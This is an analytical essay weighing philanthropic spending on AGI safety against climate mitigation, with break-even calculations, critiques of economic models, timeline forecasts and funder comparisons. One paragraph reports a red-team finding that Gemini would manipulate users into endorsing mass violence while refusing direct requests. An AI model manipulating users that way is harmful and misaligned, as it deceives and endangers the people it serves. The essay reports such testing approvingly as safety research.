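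Economists and others noticed this gap. Jones also offers a simpler calculation, in which 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. In his conference slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari puts two question marks over that number. He also thinks it is less clear what investing in AI safety involves than it was for COVID-19, and he finds the trends and probabilities of climate change more predictable. In an online discussion, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a commenter who had seen only a summary of Jones's paper asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar.

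### Checking the units

The 15.8% result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000, a quarter of its cost. Even removing all the removable risk would be worth only $50,000.

The problem comes from mixing years with decades. In the March 2025 draft, Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income, but in the same formula he enters the value of a life as 180 years of consumption. In ten-year units, the number should be 18. As a result, the model counts a sacrifice of $134,000 as about $13,400, which makes spending $33,000 on safety look well worth it.

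Jones's August 2025 slides keep the same inputs and results. Their baseline assumption is that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which means spending $85,000 a person for a benefit worth $25,000. The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford article about the research, still gives an average of slightly more than 8%. Any version with these inputs and results has the same problem.

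Replacing 180 with 18 and changing nothing else lowers the baseline benefit of the first dollar spent on safety to about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. It is also zero in every other case in the table and, by a rough calculation, in more than four in five of the simulations.

The corrected model's answer depends on the assumed inputs, so it does not show that AI safety is a waste of money. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. A risk of 5% would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a risk of 10% would justify the original 15.8%. The last two AI Impacts surveys had medians of 5% and 10%, but on a question that covered more than extinction.

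Jones's estimate of what safety is worth does not depend on the mistaken units. If 340 million Americans each value removing a 1% risk at $100,000, removing it is worth $34 trillion to them. The $1.85 billion that the main philanthropic funders expected to give in 2026 would pay for itself by removing about 1/18,000 of that risk. At the end of his slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. If the government spent that much every year for ten years, it would need to remove about 3% of the risk to break even, but on his baseline curve it would remove only 1.2%.

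### A break-even example

The same values can be used to compare AGI safety with climate mitigation. Suppose that a funder has $1 billion, that preventing a tonne of emissions costs $50, that all the cuts are additional and that the social cost of carbon is $190 a tonne. The climate benefit is:

> $1 billion ÷ $50 × $190 = $3.8 billion

For AGI safety, suppose that an extinction would kill 340 million Americans and that each life is worth $10 million. Their lives are then worth $3,400 trillion in total, and the two uses of the money are equally good if the $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by:

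> $3.8 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 1.1 in a million

The break-even level is the total cut in risk over the whole period of danger. Chevalier's figures for asteroid defence imply a cut of about 4 in a million per $1 billion, more than three times that level, which makes it look easy to reach. But engineers have a well-defined way of deflecting an asteroid, which they tested successfully in space in 2022, so asteroid defence may be a poor guide to AGI safety.

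Jones's baseline curve gives a much smaller effect for AI. On this curve, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, removes a quarter of the risk, and $1 billion is one part in 29,000 of that sum. The curve is slightly steeper at the start, and the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.12 in a million. That reduction is worth about $410 million, which is roughly a ninth of the climate benefit and less than the $1 billion spent.

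The earlier illustration with logarithmic returns, which gave a 20% chance of success by the time spending reached 100 times past spending, produces a very different answer. In that illustration, the next $1 billion raised the chance of a solution by 3 percentage points. If a solution removes a 1% risk of extinction, the money lowers that risk by about 300 in a million. That reduction is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly 270 times the climate benefit.

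| Use of $1 billion | Cut in extinction risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AGI safety on Jones's baseline curve | 0.12 in a million | $0.41 billion |
| Climate mitigation | Counted in tonnes; break-even is 1.1 in a million | $3.8 billion |
| AGI safety with logarithmic returns | 300 in a million | $1,000 billion |

Both AI figures are based on the same 1% risk and a value of $10 million per life, yet one is about 2,500 times the other. The difference comes entirely from the assumed relationship between spending and safety. Jones starts with the effect of spending a year's GDP and scales it down almost linearly to the first dollar. The logarithmic method starts with the effect of spending 100 times as much as in the past and assumes that the earliest dollars achieve the most. Nobody has evidence about the effects of spending on either scale.

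On Jones's type of curve, AGI safety would match climate mitigation if removing half of the removable risk cost about $3 trillion instead of $29 trillion. On the logarithmic curve, AGI safety would fall to break-even only if the chance of success were less than 0.1% instead of 20%. If other funders will have spent $10 billion by the time AGI arrives, an extra $1 billion lowers the risk by only about 41 in a million on that curve, which is still well above break-even.

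### Changing the inputs

The break-even figure of 1.1 in a million also depends on the cost of cutting emissions, the harm they do and the value of a life. Each row below changes one of these assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Climate benefit from $1 billion | Break-even cut in extinction risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.8 billion | 1.1 |
| Social cost of carbon is $46 a tonne | $0.92 billion | 0.27 |
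| Social cost of carbon is $1,000 a tonne | $20 billion | 5.9 |
| Only 40% of the cuts are additional | $1.5 billion | 0.45 |
| Climate advocacy prevents a tonne for $1 | $190 billion | 56 |
| A life is worth $0.75 million, as in Chevalier's asteroid calculation | $3.8 billion | 15 |

In every row, climate mitigation does better than AGI safety on Jones's baseline curve but worse on the first logarithmic estimate of 300 in a million. Successful climate advocacy would still do better than AGI safety on the lower logarithmic estimate of 41 in a million, but nobody can verify the assumed cost of $1 a tonne.

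The reduction in risk is also proportional to the starting risk on both curves. If the starting risk of extinction is 10%, the first $1 billion on Jones's curve would lower it by 1.2 in a million, almost exactly the break-even level. If the starting risk is 0.1%, the first $1 billion on the logarithmic curve would still lower it by 30 in a million.

The comparison so far is unfair to AGI safety because the $190 figure covers climate damage worldwide, while the other side counts only American lives. One way to correct this is to count lives worldwide too. If people in other countries value their lives at the same multiple of income as Americans do, the world's 8.2 billion lives are worth about $1.4 million each. The break-even point then falls to 0.3 in a million, and climate mitigation is still the better use of resources on Jones's curve, by a factor of less than three. If every life counts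 as $10 million, the break-even point is 0.05 in a million, and AGI safety is the better use on both curves.

The other correction is to count only Americans on both sides. At the first Trump administration's domestic figure of $6 a tonne, the climate spending brings only $120 million of benefit, and AGI safety again brings more on both curves. On Jones's curve, though, both uses of the money bring less benefit than they cost, so an American government that cared only about its own citizens would choose neither.

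All of these figures assume that safety work lowers the risk. The commenter who asked about Jones's assumptions also observed that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse, and feared that spending $100 billion a year might do harm overall. Suppose the $1 billion either lowers the risk by 300 in a million or raises it by the same amount. AGI safety then beats climate mitigation as long as the chance of harm is below about 49.8%. A donor who thinks the harm could be much larger than the benefit needs better odds that the work helps.

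### Other economic models of AI safety

Other economists have concluded that AI safety deserves much more money, but they too assume what the money can achieve. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in exchange for the faster economic growth that advanced AI might bring, and how much the planner should pay to avoid that risk. They find that the planner should pay a lot even if the probability of catastrophe is low, and might prefer not to build the technology if nobody can make it safe. They infer that the world is investing far too little in safety, but that conclusion also requires evidence that more spending would lower the risk.

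Growiec and Prettner's answer also depends on how much people gain from becoming extremely rich. They assume that wellbeing levels off as consumption rises, so great wealth can't make up for a high risk of extinction. Jones found something similar in earlier work, which he summarises in the August slides. He supposed that AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone. A person whose wellbeing rose by the same amount with each doubling of consumption would accept a 33% chance. Someone for whom extra consumption loses its value faster would accept 2% or less, but might accept 25% if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases. If AI could save that many lives, safety measures that delay it would lead to more deaths from disease, as well as costing money.

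*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures the resources used for safety in units of computing power. An AI company divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the starting case, safety gets 5%, customers get 45% and capability research gets 50%, and the most advanced AI arrives after 18 months. A regulator then moves some of the customers' share into safety, mostly early on, so that the knowledge gained protects people for longer. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service during that period.

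This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. These reductions are far larger than Jones's. If each American life is valued at $10 million, the second reduction, of 11 percentage points, would be worth about $370 trillion. But Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, and the model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that reduces every later danger. If that assumption holds, the model is useful for comparing ways to pay for safety research, but it provides no evidence for the assumption.

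The result in Gan's model also depends on additionality. If much safety progress would happen without dedicated computing power, adding more computing power achieves relatively little, and slowing capability research becomes more attractive because it allows more time for that progress.

### Counting future generations

Jones's baseline ignores people not yet born. When he adds one future population the size of today's, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year, and average spending in the simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4%. He counts each newborn's life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so survival becomes roughly three times as valuable. With consistent units, adding this population raises optimal spending in the baseline from zero to about 4.9% of GDP a year.

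There is good reason to make some such addition when comparing AI with climate, because the social cost of carbon already includes damage to future people, discounted at 2% a year in the $190 estimate. At that rate, if population and living standards stayed constant, everything more than 40 years away would make up about 45% of the total value of the future. Treating both causes alike would nearly double the value of preventing extinction and lower the break-even point from 1.1 in a million to about 0.6 in a million.

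Longtermists, who think that influencing the far future is among the most important things people can do, usually hold that people's welfare shouldn't count for less merely because they live later. On their view, extinction could prevent trillions of lives. If the future were worth 1,000 times as much as the lives of people alive today, the break-even point would be about 0.001 in a million, and AGI safety would be by far the better use of resources on either curve.

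Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this reasoning goes too far. It would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and no democratic government could adopt that as policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Their position avoids the hardest ethical disputes, but it makes the effectiveness of the spending more important, because an almost unlimited benefit can no longer justify a very small reduction in risk.

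The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the benefit is so large. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that if humanity survives this century, it still has to survive the next one. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century and each century of human life has the same value. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. If humanity survives this century, it will last five centuries on average, counting this one, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of one century's value.

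The result is the same at any level of risk. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the expected future is shorter by the same proportion. High estimates of existential risk can therefore make it less plausible that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

The main response to this is that the present is an unusually dangerous time, and that the risk will fall once people learn to control technologies such as AI. If the risk falls to 0.01% a century after this one, survivors can expect about 10,000 centuries, and the same 2-point cut is worth 200 centuries instead of a tenth of one. Thorstad thinks longtermists need much better evidence for such a steep and lasting fall. A well-designed AI system could bring it about by helping to prevent later disasters, but that is a further assumption about what AI safety work would achieve.

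In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that some calculations assume a future population near the maximum that Earth or space could support. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, so the actual number could be far smaller.

If the far future does dominate the comparison, climate mitigation should also get credit for reducing existential risk. The $1 billion prevents 20 million tonnes of emissions. Suppose each of the next 2 trillion tonnes, about 35 years of emissions at the current rate, adds equally to the risk from climate change. The money then removes 1/100,000 of that risk. If climate change's total contribution to existential risk is 1 in 10,000, as 80,000 Hours estimates, the money lowers existential risk by about 0.001 in a million. That is less than 1/100 of the reduction from spending it on AI safety under Jones's curve. With the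 earlier, very pessimistic illustration of a 7.5% risk from climate change, the reduction is 0.75 in a million, which is six times the AI safety figure under Jones's curve but 1/400 of the figure under logarithmic returns.

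## Dividing a budget between the two

After comparing climate mitigation with AGI safety, a funder still has to decide whether to give everything to the better option or divide the money. That choice depends heavily on the size of the budget.

### Small and large budgets

A small gift barely changes how much good the next dollar does, so a small donor should give everything to the cause where a dollar does more good. A large funder uses up the best opportunities as it spends, so it should divide its money until the last dollar given to each cause does the same amount of good.

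In an invented example, climate advocacy receives $600 million a year, and another $1 million would do 2 units of good. AGI safety receives $100 million, and another $1 million would do 3 units. Returns are logarithmic in both fields, so the marginal return halves when total spending doubles. With spending in millions, it is 1,200 ÷ total for climate and 300 ÷ total for AGI safety. A foundation with $100 million that gives *x* million to AGI safety should choose *x* so that:

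> 300 ÷ (100 + *x*) = 1,200 ÷ (600 + 100 − *x*)

The answer is *x* = 60. The same method works for other budgets.

| Budget | AGI safety | Climate advocacy | Good done by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | Nothing | 3 units in AGI safety, 2 in climate |
| $100 million | $60 million | $40 million | 1.9 units in each |
| $1.3 billion | $300 million | $1 billion | 0.75 units in each |

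Any donor with less than $50 million should give all of it to AGI safety, while a government with $1.3 billion should give more than three-quarters to climate. The recommendations differ only because the budgets differ in size, since the donor and the government agree about the facts.

A slightly wrong split does only a little less good than the best one. The foundation does 218 units of good with the best split, 208 if it gives everything to AGI safety and 185 if it gives everything to climate. Misjudging the returns could reduce the total by far more.

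Uncertainty doesn't give a small donor a reason to split if they want to do the most expected good. If the 3 units were an even chance of 6 units or none, AGI safety would still be the better choice on average. Splitting lowers the chance of achieving nothing, but that matters only to a donor who cares about avoiding that outcome apart from its effect on expected good.

80,000 Hours similarly advises individuals to imagine the ideal distribution of the world's resources, look for the problems that fall furthest short of their share, and pick one that suits them. A large group has more reason to spread across fields, because it can run out of good opportunities in one field and members who explore a new one can tell the others what they find. Ten thousand donors with $10,000 each have $100 million between them, so an adviser they all follow should divide the donors as the foundation divides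 its money.

### Why large projects affect one another

The calculation above treats the return on climate spending as independent of what happens in AGI safety. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this assumption fails for projects large enough to change a whole society's consumption.

In one of their examples, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption today and at that date. Preventing one is worth a sacrifice of up to 40%, so each project seems worthwhile. The table shows the results when consumption starts at 1 and welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, which makes losses hurt more as people get poorer.

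| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing exactly one of the two catastrophes. Paying for that leaves people with less, so they feel any further sacrifice more. Preventing the other catastrophe is then worth only 33% of their remaining consumption but still costs 35%.

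Starting with the project that looks best can also be a mistake. In another example, preventing catastrophe A is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing B or C is worth 37.5% and costs 20% each. A society that could prevent only one should choose A. If it can prevent several, it should prevent B and C but not A.

Martin and Pindyck also make rough estimates for seven catastrophes, which do not include AI. They give a climate catastrophe a 0.4% chance each year and assume that society could prevent it for 4% of consumption. If people are moderately averse to large losses, society should prevent all but the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If people are much more averse, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call these numbers speculative, and the climate result changes with the level of aversion assumed,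 which is a good reason not to use them to judge climate policy.

Most funders can ignore this problem. The main philanthropic funders expected to give AGI safety $1.85 billion in 2026, about 0.002% of world income. That is far too little to affect what people can afford elsewhere. Mitigation is estimated to need $7.8 trillion a year, which is enough to matter, although much of it would replace spending on fossil fuel equipment and earn a return. Governments planning on that scale should consider their large projects together.

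Extinction also differs from the catastrophes in this model because it would leave nobody to benefit from other projects, such as climate mitigation. The model's catastrophes leave survivors, who are poorer and so gain more from avoiding the next loss. A 10% chance of extinction by 2050 therefore lowers the value to people of climate benefits after 2050 by about 10%, which is minor compared with the dispute over the social cost of carbon.

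### When the money has to work

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mainly on the total amount people have emitted. Delay does the most harm when it leads to new equipment. A coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year for 40 years adds 200 million tonnes, and its owner will be reluctant to close it early. *$178M Over Six Years* (Founders Pledge, 2026) argues that new coal plants in Asia are unlikely to be retired, which is why the Founders Pledge Climate Fund supports research on running them with low-carbon heat. The fund tries to spend donations within a year because it thinks the value of a climate grant falls quickly.

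AGI safety work may have to succeed before AGI arrives, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares several of them, including the prediction of "AGI 2027" in the annual *State of AI Report*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports the latest estimate from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. Inc. Russia reports an estimate from his co-founder Shane Legg, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for an earlier milestone.

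| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | AGI | 65% chance by 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI that a company would sooner keep than all its human software engineers | Median of mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI that beats nine in ten professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

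Some of this spread comes from differing definitions of AGI. An AI system could replace programmers years before it met the panel's standard, and Lee points out that nobody can score a prediction of AGI unless it defines the term. In a poll of 103 AI researchers described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough.

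Forecasters who expect AGI soon have been moving their dates earlier. Hassabis was still saying five to ten years in December 2025, though he admits that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take the technology seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had predicted slightly faster progress, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. This is a reason to take the early dates seriously, but a short record of predicting steady progress does not show who is right about the remaining obstacles.

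AGI safety money that can take effect in time is worth more if AGI arrives early. In the earlier illustration with logarithmic returns, an extra $1 million adds more to the chance of success when total spending before AGI arrives is smaller. If AGI arrives in 2028, after $5 billion of spending, the extra $1 million adds about 0.0009 percentage points. If AGI arrives in 2050, after $50 billion, the same $1 million adds a tenth as much. A donor who gives the 2028 date a 30% chance and the 2050 date the rest would still expect about four-fifths of the benefit to come from the 2028 case.

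That result assumes the work finishes in time. A donor preparing for AGI in 2028 should fund tests and safeguards that developers can use within a year or two rather than a doctoral programme, which would make sense if AGI were decades away. Donations saved for later could also arrive too late if AGI comes early. Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund, for example, invests donations and may hold them for decades.

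Early AGI would also change the value of climate work. If it went well, it might make clean energy cheaper and some of today's climate work unnecessary, although rapid economic growth could raise emissions. If AGI arrives late, the world has to cut emissions using technology much like today's, and later donors have more time to fund safety research. An earlier forecast therefore favours spending more of the budget on AGI safety and less on climate. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* suggests that climate researchers plan for several such futures, because the timing could change the relative value of their short-term and long-term work.

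### Who has to act

A funder also needs to know whose behaviour determines the result. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied similar distinctions to global problems.

Climate mitigation depends on total effort, because warming depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. A tonne cut in one country helps even if its neighbours do nothing, so a donor can look for the cheapest cuts anywhere. But a country pays the full cost of its own cuts and gets only a small share of the benefit. If a country would suffer 1% of the world's climate damage, and a tonne does $190 of harm, self-interest justifies spending only $1.90 to avoid emitting that tonne.

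Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link problem is a low-lying island where each family builds the sea wall on its own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so raising a higher section adds no protection. Barrett's example is disease eradication, which fails if even one country can't control the disease. Rich countries therefore have good reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

In a best-shot problem, one success is enough, as when a single country deflects an asteroid. One funder can then help the whole world without waiting for an agreement, but a second team doing the same work adds little unless the first fails.

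AGI safety combines the last two. Only one group needs to discover a safety method if others can copy it, so a single donor or country can reasonably fund the research. People's safety may then depend on the least careful developer who can build a dangerous system. If two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a third has a 10% chance, halving the danger at one of the first two lowers the total risk by about 0.4 percentage points. Halving it at the third lowers the total risk by 4.9 points, 11 times as much.

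A donor who pays for better safety at an already careful company may achieve little. Making safety methods cheap to adopt or supporting rules that cover every developer would be more useful. A country can require precautions from companies that sell there, but it can't control a foreign developer whose systems it doesn't buy.

Barrett also describes goods that require mutual restraint, meaning that all countries must refrain from something. This category may fit AGI better than disease eradication does. A country that helps eradicate smallpox has little to gain from bringing it back, while a company or government that breaks an agreement to slow AI development could gain a great deal. Funding for such an agreement should therefore also cover ways to verify compliance.

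### Paying in stages

Funders can learn about an uncertain project by paying for a small test, stating in advance which results would lead them to expand or end their support, and then deciding again. If a project costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of producing $20 million of benefit, its expected benefit is $4 million and a funder should reject it. If a $300,000 pilot could show reliably whether the project would work, the funder would pay the $5 million only in the successful case:

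> 0.2 × ($20 million − $5 million) − $0.3 million = $2.7 million

The value depends on how well the pilot separates good projects from bad ones. If half of the projects that would fail also pass the pilot, the expected gain drops to $0.7 million.

Founders Pledge has taken a similar approach to its coal research. Tsinghua University spent three years studying how to convert Chinese coal plants to nuclear heat, and the work interested large utilities. Founders Pledge is now making a second round of grants.

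Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI. The group had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly. Google then reduced the rate of such manipulation on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for new tests that European regulators can use.

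The tests below are invented, but they resemble these projects.

| | Climate policy grant | AGI safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small test | $300,000 over 18 months to study the conversion of two coal plants and advise officials | $200,000 over six months to develop a test for manipulation by AI models |
| Expand if | A utility pays for its own site study, or officials add conversion to a draft plan and confirm that the research influenced them | Two outside teams get scores within five points of each other, and a developer or regulator acts on the results |
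| End if | No utility or agency wants further work after 18 months | The scores vary too much, or a developer's fix fails when testers reword the requests |
| Still unknown after success | Whether anyone will convert a plant | Whether the chance of a catastrophe will fall |

A vote in parliament would be a poor test for the climate grant because one politician can decide it for unrelated reasons. The test for the AI grant requires outside teams to agree because, as Founders Pledge notes, the same model can score differently on the same benchmark when nobody records the testing conditions.

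Staged funding favours projects that can show early results. A funder who had demanded a working vaccine from coronavirus researchers in 2019 would have stopped funding them too soon, so each stage's test has to match what a good project could achieve by then. Several stages may also take too long if AGI arrives in 2028.

### Whether the two compete in practice

Some critics worry that concern about AI takes attention from other causes. Blake Richards and colleagues, in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), argued that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from problems such as climate change.

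The totals show no obvious sign of this. Foundation giving to climate mitigation rose 30% in 2024, while public interest in AI was growing quickly. In 2026, the Founders Pledge Climate Fund received $60 million from a donor who had also made very large gifts in the two previous years. But nobody can observe whether climate giving would have grown faster without AI.

Critics also expected other harms from AI, such as discrimination and fraud, to lose attention, and there is more evidence about these. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both, as well as catastrophic risks. Days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that included AI's effects on rights and jobs. Concern about one danger from AI may draw attention to others, but it is unclear why that would help climate mitigation.

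The clearest example of AI work displacing climate work is 80,000 Hours, which decided in April 2025 to concentrate on the transition to AGI and no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI. Its staff is small, so researching AI leaves less time for climate. Graduates choosing a career and foundations free to fund either cause face the same tradeoff.

Most climate finance could never have gone to AGI safety, because banks lend to wind farms expecting repayment and people buy electric cars to drive them. Governments can also make polluters pay through carbon prices. AI companies could pay for much of the safety work on their own systems, voluntarily or because the law requires it, and governments could fund independent testing. Some new donors made their money from AI, according to August 2026 press coverage listed by Founders Pledge. Their gifts would add to AGI safety funding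 without reducing climate funding, but those who own shares in AI companies may be reluctant to support rules that would slow those companies down.

### How two advisers allocate resources

80,000 Hours, which mainly advises people on careers, publishes a list of the most pressing problems. The version that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January ranks AI systems that seek power first, extreme concentration of power second and climate change last of nine. 80,000 Hours still considers the problems near the bottom of the list far more pressing than most of what people work on.

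80,000 Hours prioritizes risks from AGI mainly because AGI may arrive soon and could cause several enormous problems, while few people are working to prevent them. It estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing risks from AI. Its article *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on the narrower problem of aligning and controlling AI systems at about 1,000. The article also says that 80,000 Hours is more open than many people to problems where nobody is sure what to do.

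80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) calls the focus on AGI a significant bet and accepts that progress might stall or the danger might be smaller than the organization thinks. Someone who cared only about people alive today would plausibly still rank AI near the top if they thought AGI was likely to be transformative by 2030. Someone who rejected the whole outlook would rank global health higher. 80,000 Hours refers readers who want to donate to climate work to Founders Pledge.

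By contrast, Founders Pledge paid out nearly $40 million in climate grants in 2025 and planned at least as much for 2026. Its fund for global catastrophic risks directed just over $1 million to frontier AI projects in the first half of 2026. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports that the wider programme, which received $10.8 million in 2025, concentrated on competition between the United States, Russia and China.

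At a yearly rate, Founders Pledge's climate grants come to almost 20 times its frontier AI grants. Its donors choose between separate funds, and very large gifts from one anonymous donor account for much of the climate money. The amounts are therefore better evidence of what donors wanted to support than of where Founders Pledge thinks the next dollar would do the most good.

Within climate, Founders Pledge deliberately funds work in several regions and with politicians of different parties, so that one election is less likely to undo everything. Its *Support High-Impact Climate Solutions* argues that political risks are severe in every major region and that no strategy is sure to succeed. A large funder could apply the same reasoning across causes, but a person with one career can't, which is part of why 80,000 Hours gives more concentrated advice.

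### Common errors

People often compare the best of one field with the average of another. German solar subsidies look far better than a typical AI safety grant, and the research that founded a new field of AI safety looks far better than a typical carbon credit. If two fields each have one project that does 100 units of good and nine that do 1 unit, the average in each is 10.9, so comparing the best project in one with the average in the other makes the first field look about nine times better when the two are identical. A comparison probably has this problem if it sets a famous success in one field against a total or an average in the other.

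Another mistake is to count promised emissions cuts as achieved. Countries' current policies fall short of their pledges, and most carbon credits in the review described earlier did not represent real reductions. AI companies' safety commitments need the same scepticism. A funder may be making this mistake if the evidence for a result is a target, a signature or a new law, with no later measurement. To correct for it, the funder can multiply the promised result by the share of similar promises kept in the past.

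Another easy mistake is to treat an unmeasured effect as zero, as happens when someone leaves a spreadsheet cell blank and then adds up the column, or when a fund accepts only projects with a known cost per result. Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* warns that uncertainty does not imply ignorance. The opposite mistake is to fill the blank with a number chosen to support a preferred conclusion. It is safer to enter a range and check whether the decision changes anywhere within it. For AGI safety, the range should include harm as well as benefit.
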